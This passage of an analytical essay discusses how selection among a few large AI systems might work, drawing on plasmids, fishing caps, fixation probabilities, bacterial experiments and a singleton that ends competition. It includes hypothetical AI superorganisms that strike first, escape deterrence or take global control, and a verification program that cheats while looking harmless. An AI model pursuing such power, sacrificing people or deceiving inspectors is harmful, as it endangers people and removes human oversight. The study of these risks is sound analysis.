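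Shahzadi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which plasmids and the chromosome compete for the cell's resources. Selection on cells favours less plasmid DNA, while selection on plasmids favours more. The balance between the two sets the total amount of plasmid DNA, so longer plasmids must have fewer copies. The model predicts an exponent of −1, at which this total would be the same for plasmids of every length. The researchers attribute the difference from −0.71 to simplifications such as treating all genes as equally burdensome.

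Long plasmids have few copies, which is good evidence that size and number compete for a limited budget, as they do in the AI example. It is weaker evidence about a cap, because size seems to influence number, and nothing here shows that restricting the number of copies makes plasmids longer.

However, two plasmid copies sometimes fuse into a ring of double length, called a dimer. In one well-studied family, the control system in effect limits the number of points where replication starts, and a dimer has two. A cell full of dimers therefore has half as many separate molecules and is more likely to produce a daughter cell with no plasmids. Yet dimers spread inside the cell because their two starting points let them replicate about twice as often as single plasmids. In 1993, David Summers and colleagues named this the "dimer catastrophe". Many of these plasmids carry a site where the cell's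 enzymes can split dimers back into single plasmids.

The cell's limit counts two joined plasmids as two copies, so joining gives them no advantage under it. Joined plasmids spread because being joined helps them compete with their neighbours. A cap that counted every copy inside an integrated AI system would likewise remove one reason to join copies, but they might still be joined for other reasons, such as working better as a team.

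### Salmon boats in British Columbia

Fishing provides an example of how people respond to a cap on numbers. In 1969, Canada began to limit the number of boats licensed to catch salmon in British Columbia, because too many were pursuing the same fish. The number of boats fell over the following years, but owners replaced old boats with larger and better-equipped ones, a practice economists call "capital stuffing". As a result, investment per boat rose and the fleet could still catch too many fish.

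The government then restricted the tonnage of replacement boats. Owners could still install stronger engines and better equipment, and for a time they could combine the licences of several small boats to build one large one. This rule encouraged consolidation, and owners kept the allowances they combined, unlike AI lineages that had to give one up when they merged. But owners retired the small boats and transferred their licences, so the boats themselves did not become parts of the large one.

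Competition for a shared catch made the response stronger. If ten identical boats divide a fixed catch, each gets 10%. An owner who doubles one boat's fishing power raises its share to 2/11, or about 18%. Once all the owners have done the same, each is back to 10% and has paid for a more powerful boat. The AI example leaves out this competition. Developers competing for the same customers might enlarge their copies well beyond the best size for a lineage without competitors, because each would lose customers if it stopped while the others continued.

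## Whether selection would stop or move to the larger units

A cap on numbers would not stop evolution by itself. If regulators allowed only ten large AI systems and developers filled every vacancy, a lineage that took more than its share of the vacancies would still spread. The red and green bacteria evolved in the same way while the experimenters held them to 60 wells. Population genetics gives an exact answer to how strongly selection acts on so few wholes, and a recent experiment with bacteria tests part of that answer, but what would happen among large AI systems is open to argument.

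### Selection among a few wholes

The usual model, which Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, keeps a population at a constant size, N. At each step one individual reproduces and its offspring takes the place of a random member. A variant with relative fitness r is r times as likely as an ordinary individual to be the one that reproduces. Eventually the descendants of one individual fill every place. *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* (2019) gives the chance that a single new variant will be that individual:

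(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

The formula is easy to check with two individuals. The first step that changes the population leaves either two copies of the variant or none, and the variant is r times as likely to take over as to disappear. If r is 1.1, its chance of taking over is 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. A neutral variant, which is neither better nor worse, has a chance of 1/N.

| Number of wholes | Neutral variant takes over | Variant 10% better takes over | Better variant compared with neutral | Variant 10% worse takes over |
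|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 91 times | Almost never |
| 100 | 1% | 9.1% | 9.1 times | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 10% | 14.8% | 1.5 times | 5.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 52.4% | 1.05 times | 47.4% |

Even among 1,000 wholes, the better variant usually disappears, because chance can remove it while it is still rare. *Fixation probabilities on superstars, revisited and revised* (2013) notes that, in the model generally, an advantage raises the probability of success without guaranteeing it. But a worse variant almost never takes over in a population of that size. In very small populations, drift, which is change by chance, outweighs selection. A worse variant takes over about 6% of the time among ten wholes, and nearly as often as the better variant among two.

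Small populations also produce fewer new variants to select from. If every whole is equally likely to produce an improvement, 1,000 wholes produce 100 times as many improvements per generation as ten do. Each improvement is somewhat less likely to spread in the larger population, but about 61 times as many still spread.

A strict cap would weaken selection further, because a place has to become vacant before anything can fill it. Suppose there are two wholes and one shuts down for reasons unrelated to its quality. The other fills the vacancy however good or bad it is, so an advantage in filling vacancies makes no difference. With more wholes, the result also depends on which ones can replace which. According to *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating*, computer searches have found that when deaths come first, an advantageous variant is less likely to take over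 in most small networks than in a population where any member can replace any other.

These figures assume an advantage of 10%, and AI systems might differ by far more. A variant twice as fit as its rivals takes over a population of ten about half the time, which is five times the chance of a neutral variant. But in a population of N wholes, no advantage can raise the chance of takeover more than N times, because a neutral variant's chance is already 1/N.

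Large AI systems could still change under weak selection, because developers can improve a system deliberately without waiting for a better variant to displace its competitors. But with only a few large systems, competition between them would be a poor way to weed out bad changes, whether they arose by accident or from a developer's mistake.

### The classic objection to group selection

Biologists had a similar argument about animal groups in the 1960s. In 1962, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that many animals limit their breeding so that their group does not exhaust its food, and that groups without this restraint die out. George Williams replied in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that groups are far fewer than individuals and replace one another much more slowly, so selection among groups cannot produce many adaptations.

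The difference in speed matters most when selection on parts and selection on wholes favour opposite traits. Suppose the parts of a whole reproduce once a day, the whole reproduces once a year, and defectors gain 1% on cooperators in each generation of parts. By the time the whole reproduces, the ratio of defectors to cooperators has grown 38-fold, and selection among wholes can act to reverse this only once a year.

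John Maynard Smith, who had criticised Wynne-Edwards in 1964, later stated the condition in a form resembling the spread of a disease. Selfish migrants can infect a cooperative group, and if they take it over, the group eventually dies out. Cooperation lasts only if a group that has been taken over infects fewer than one other group, on average, before it dies out.

Neither argument rules out transitions in individuality, and Maynard Smith went on to write the 1995 book about them with Szathmáry. A single-cell bottleneck or effective policing removes most of the selection on parts, so selection among wholes no longer has to act faster to prevail. The objection about numbers still applies, because a population of ten AI systems gives selection little to act on even if nothing opposes it.

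### Eight lineages of bacteria

An experiment published in 2025 shows that selection among very few wholes can still produce a complex adaptation. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey put *Pseudomonas fluorescens* through much the same cycle of sticky and smooth cells as Hammerschmidt and colleagues had. But they started each phase from a single cell, so every switch required a new mutation. They used four populations of eight lineages, and surviving lineages again replaced those that failed.

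In each of three populations, the descendants of one lineage took over and then failed less often. Two of these lineages had damaged DNA repair genes, which raised their genome-wide mutation rates 300-fold and 350-fold. In the fourth population, all the lineages failed at around the 48th switch, which left no survivor to replace them.

The remaining population went through 80 switches and evolved a more precise way of switching. A sequence of seven DNA letters in one regulatory gene began to duplicate. Gaining an extra copy disabled the gene and made the cells sticky, and losing it restored the gene and made them smooth. Extra copies also made further changes in copy number more likely, so lineages with more copies switched faster. In cells with five extra copies, such mutations occurred in that gene about 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor, while the mutation rate elsewhere stayed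 normal. Once lineages began switching this way, the share that failed at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

Barnett and colleagues then founded 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, cut the population in each vial by a factor of 30 and required a switch every day. Most lineages made the first switch by losing their extra copy, and all of these died out at the next switch. The survivors had gained copies instead. After ten switches they had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

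The takeovers alone are weak evidence of selection. If two of eight equally good lineages fail in each round and random survivors replace them, one lineage will become the ancestor of all eight by chance in roughly 25 rounds. The fall in failures, the gene that caused it, and the rapid gain of copies under the stricter rules are better evidence. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a review, says the experiment proves that the capacity to evolve can itself evolve. That is a fair claim about what is possible, but the gene-specific switch arose in only one of four populations.

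Selection succeeded with so few lineages because they differed in whether they survived, and selection between them was repeated dozens of times. Each mutation that caused a switch also helped the cells in the vial at that moment, so selection on lineages mostly acted on different ways of making a switch that selection on cells already favoured. Williams and Maynard Smith were concerned with traits that benefit the group but harm its members, which are harder to select for.

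Barnett and colleagues call their experimental conditions contrived and think such strict selection on lineages is probably uncommon in nature. They think the best natural parallel is disease-causing bacteria, which must change repeatedly to survive attacks by the immune system. A small group of AI systems would resemble the experiment if it faced the same severe challenge many times and copies of the survivors replaced the failures. A regulator would create similar conditions by shutting down every system that failed an annual test and letting developers replace those systems only with copies of ones that had passed.

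### Wholes that last without reproducing

Large AI systems might instead run for decades, growing and changing without leaving any daughter systems. Barnett's conference abstract, *Evolving evolvability via lineage selection*, describes evolution as "a game where the object is to keep playing". In his experiment, lineages persisted partly by taking over the places of others. Some philosophers and biologists think that persistence alone could be enough for selection.

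The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argues that biologists should define fitness by how well a lineage persists and treat reproduction as just one way of persisting. His examples include quaking aspen groves, which spread by growth and can live for thousands of years, and ecosystems, which have no offspring in any ordinary sense. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle makes a related argument in *Natural selection through survival alone, and the possibility of Gaia* (2014). Things that survive longer have more time to acquire more traits that help them survive, so adaptations might accumulate in something that never reproduces, perhaps even in the living Earth as a whole.

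Differences in survival alone can sort a population. Suppose 100 AI systems each have a 5% chance of being retired in any year and another 100 have a 20% chance. After 15 years, about 46 of the first kind and four of the second remain, so the share of the more durable kind has risen from 50% to over 90%. But only 50 of the 200 systems are left, and the sorting has produced nothing new.

Godfrey-Smith doubts how much selection can build when systems survive but don't reproduce. Reproduction lets selection reach combinations of changes that would otherwise almost never arise, because when a useful variant multiplies, the next improvement can occur in any of the copies. Suppose an adaptation needs two changes, and each has a 1% chance per year of occurring in any one system. If a system with the first change has multiplied to 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will acquire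 the second within a year. A lone survivor with the first change would take 100 years on average.

This reply is convincing for change that comes from rare accidents. It is less convincing for an AI system when its developers, or the system itself, can deliberately look for the second change. Such a system could become very well adapted to lasting, though mostly through learning and design.

Growth raises a different difficulty. Suppose two AI systems start with equal computing power, and one grows by 20% a year and the other by 10%. After 20 years there are still two systems, but the first has 85% of the total computing power, so its aims direct most of it. It hardly matters to people affected by those aims whether this is called selection, so a test that looks only for reproducing wholes could miss the change that concerns them most.

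### A contest between two powers

When the larger units compete by force, one conflict can decide an outcome that would take many rounds of reproduction in a larger population. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one made up of emulations that care about their own survival and the other a superorganism. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely but lose 90% of its members to retaliation.

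Each member of the first power faces a 90% chance of death, which is a strong reason not to attack. The superorganism deletes and replaces its members every day anyway, and it can use what it has captured to rebuild them on new hardware, so it regards the loss as ordinary. Shulman also mentions that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. With a doubling time of two weeks, a power reduced to a tenth of its size would recover in less than seven weeks.

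Nuclear deterrence works because the people who might order an attack do not want to die or lose their country. If two superorganisms faced each other, the threat of retaliation would deter neither, because their members would be willing to die for the group. Each would therefore have reason to fear that the other would strike first. Selection between them would favour this willingness, and harmony within each group would make that group more dangerous to its neighbours.

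The argument only partly applies to today's AI. A country that uses fleets of AI copies still consists of people, who would die in the retaliation. Deterrence weakens only to the extent that decisions pass to systems that do not mind such losses, or to people who expect to be among the surviving 10%. The thought experiment also assumes that retaliation would leave enough factories and power stations to rebuild with.

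A country could also win the competition without a war. If it allowed self-sacrificing emulations, it might grow so much faster than other countries that it could disarm them. Shulman thinks only some form of global governance could stop such competition from favouring superorganisms.

### What could end the competition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that form of governance a singleton, meaning a single decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent any rival from arising. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an alliance or an AI system. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argues that uncontrolled competition among digital minds might favour efficient ones that lack much of what people value, possibly including consciousness. He thinks humanity could reliably avoid this only by controlling its own evolution, which would take a singleton. A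 singleton could do this without abolishing competition, for example by using laws and taxes to ensure that the minds it wanted to preserve were the ones that prospered.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, without anyone deciding that the world should farm, most hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

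Assadi thinks three things might prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage. Strong coordination between separate powers could do the same by agreement. If defence became much easier than attack, each group could live as it liked without losing its place to more competitive neighbours.

Selection among wholes can stop even when there are many of them, if they cannot reach each other. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies. Until then, wholes that nobody could conquer might still compete for unclaimed territory, and the fastest to expand would end up with most of it.

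Coordination has worked on a small scale without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, as Canada had done for salmon boats in British Columbia. They also divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced these rules themselves. Canada's limit had failed because boats got bigger, but the fishers of Alanya had less to gain from a bigger boat because it could not take over the best spot.

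Shulman suggests that superorganisms could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams, made up of copies from each side, that would search both territories for violations. Any inspector could raise the alarm independently. Messages would be short and public, and frequent resets to a saved state would stop inspectors from carrying home military secrets. Enough such agreements could join many superorganisms into one singleton.

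Both sides would have to trust the software that protects the inspectors. Assadi describes a 2015 contest that asked programmers to write code for verifying nuclear disarmament that would cheat but look harmless to expert readers. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. He also doubts that AI systems could prove their intentions by showing each other their code, because a large neural network may have as much trouble reading its own inner workings as a person has reading their own brain.

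Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula. On the view that an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts the chances that these conditions fail at 70%, 60% and 50% should think an evolutionary future at least 21% likely, provided that humanity does not die out or lose control to AI first. Assadi argues that ruling out such a future takes very confident beliefs, though being 80% sure that each condition will hold is enough to lower the figure to 0.8%. But the later probabilities assume that the earlier conditions have failed, and a world too divided to form a government would probably struggle to coordinate too. Both figures are minimums, because a world government could exist and still do nothing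 about harmful competition.

### When only one whole is left

When there is only one group, the between-group term of the Price equation is zero, but the within-group term can take any value. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, writes a version of the equation for organisations that use AI, with separate within-group terms for people and AI systems. If one organisation absorbed all the others, both within-group terms would remain.

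Selection among the parts could therefore resume, as it does in cancer. Selection among elephants improved their defences against cancer, but a singleton would have no population of rivals in which better defences could spread. The singleton or its designers would have to devise effective defences in advance.

Suppose each whole has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of its parts for good. After 1,000 years, about 37 out of 100 independent wholes would still be intact, and they could replace the others. A singleton would have a 63% chance of failing in that time, with nothing to replace it. The fourth population in Barnett and colleagues' experiment ended this way when it had no surviving lineage to copy.

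Shulman's answer is that a singleton could keep resetting its parts, staffing its army, police and administration with copies of tested saved states, perhaps with one copy to watch every other resident. This policing would be far more thorough than a honeybee colony's, and it could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, can correct errors in stored information, and might return to an earlier state if their goals drift. These methods could keep the within-group term close to zero for a long time, although any flaw in a saved state would be present in every copy.

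A singleton could decline in other ways. Hanson has suggested that a world government might rot, as old firms and legal systems seem to, because no competitor would punish its failures. It might also break up. Assadi observes that no organism has included all of life, at least since its very beginning, and no state has ever ruled the world. Even a government that lasted a million years would last only a small part of the time the Earth can still support life. If the pieces inherited its institutions, the break-up would amount to reproduction, as when a honeybee colony divides, and selection among wholes could begin again.

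### What selection among wholes would favour

Selection among wholes favours whatever helps a whole last, expand and leave descendants. For large AI systems, that would probably include close control over their parts, fast growth, reliable copying and, where conditions keep changing, quick adaptation. Where wholes fight, it would also include a readiness to lose parts. None of these traits is bad in itself, and an AI system could have all of them and still treat people well. But treating people well would spread only if it helped the system compete, or if people had enough power to make it a condition of survival.

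Assadi distinguishes fitness from moral worth. Evolution has produced many good things, and he leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, but it would be a strange coincidence if what competes best were always morally best. Shulman gives an example where the two conflict. Suppose a change to an emulation's software raised output but also increased the risk of insanity or altered values. A superorganism that refused the change could fall below subsistence, while one that accepted it could expand enormously. Over many such choices, the population might lose everything its ancestors cared about. Colonists in space might similarly evolve to use nearly all their resources to reach the next star sooner, leaving little for lives worth living.

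According to a counterargument that Assadi traces to a later essay by Shulman, a far-sighted group can compete without changing its values. It can behave just as its most ruthless rival would until it is safe, then use what it has won for its original purposes. Selection would then change how groups behaved during the competition but not what they ultimately wanted. This works only if keeping its values barely hinders the group and it eventually reaches safety. A group that diverts even a few resources to kindness along the way, or can't bring itself to do what its rivals do, is still at a disadvantage.

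The small number of wholes also affects which values prevail. Among 1,000 AI systems, selection would steadily favour those that competed best, whatever their values. Among ten, a somewhat weaker competitor could still become the ancestor of all later systems, so the outcome might depend more on luck and on how the first systems were built. Shulman recommends shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection and testing, before they form superorganisms or a singleton. He worries that competition might shape it first, because a later singleton would end the competition and preserve whatever values competition had produced.
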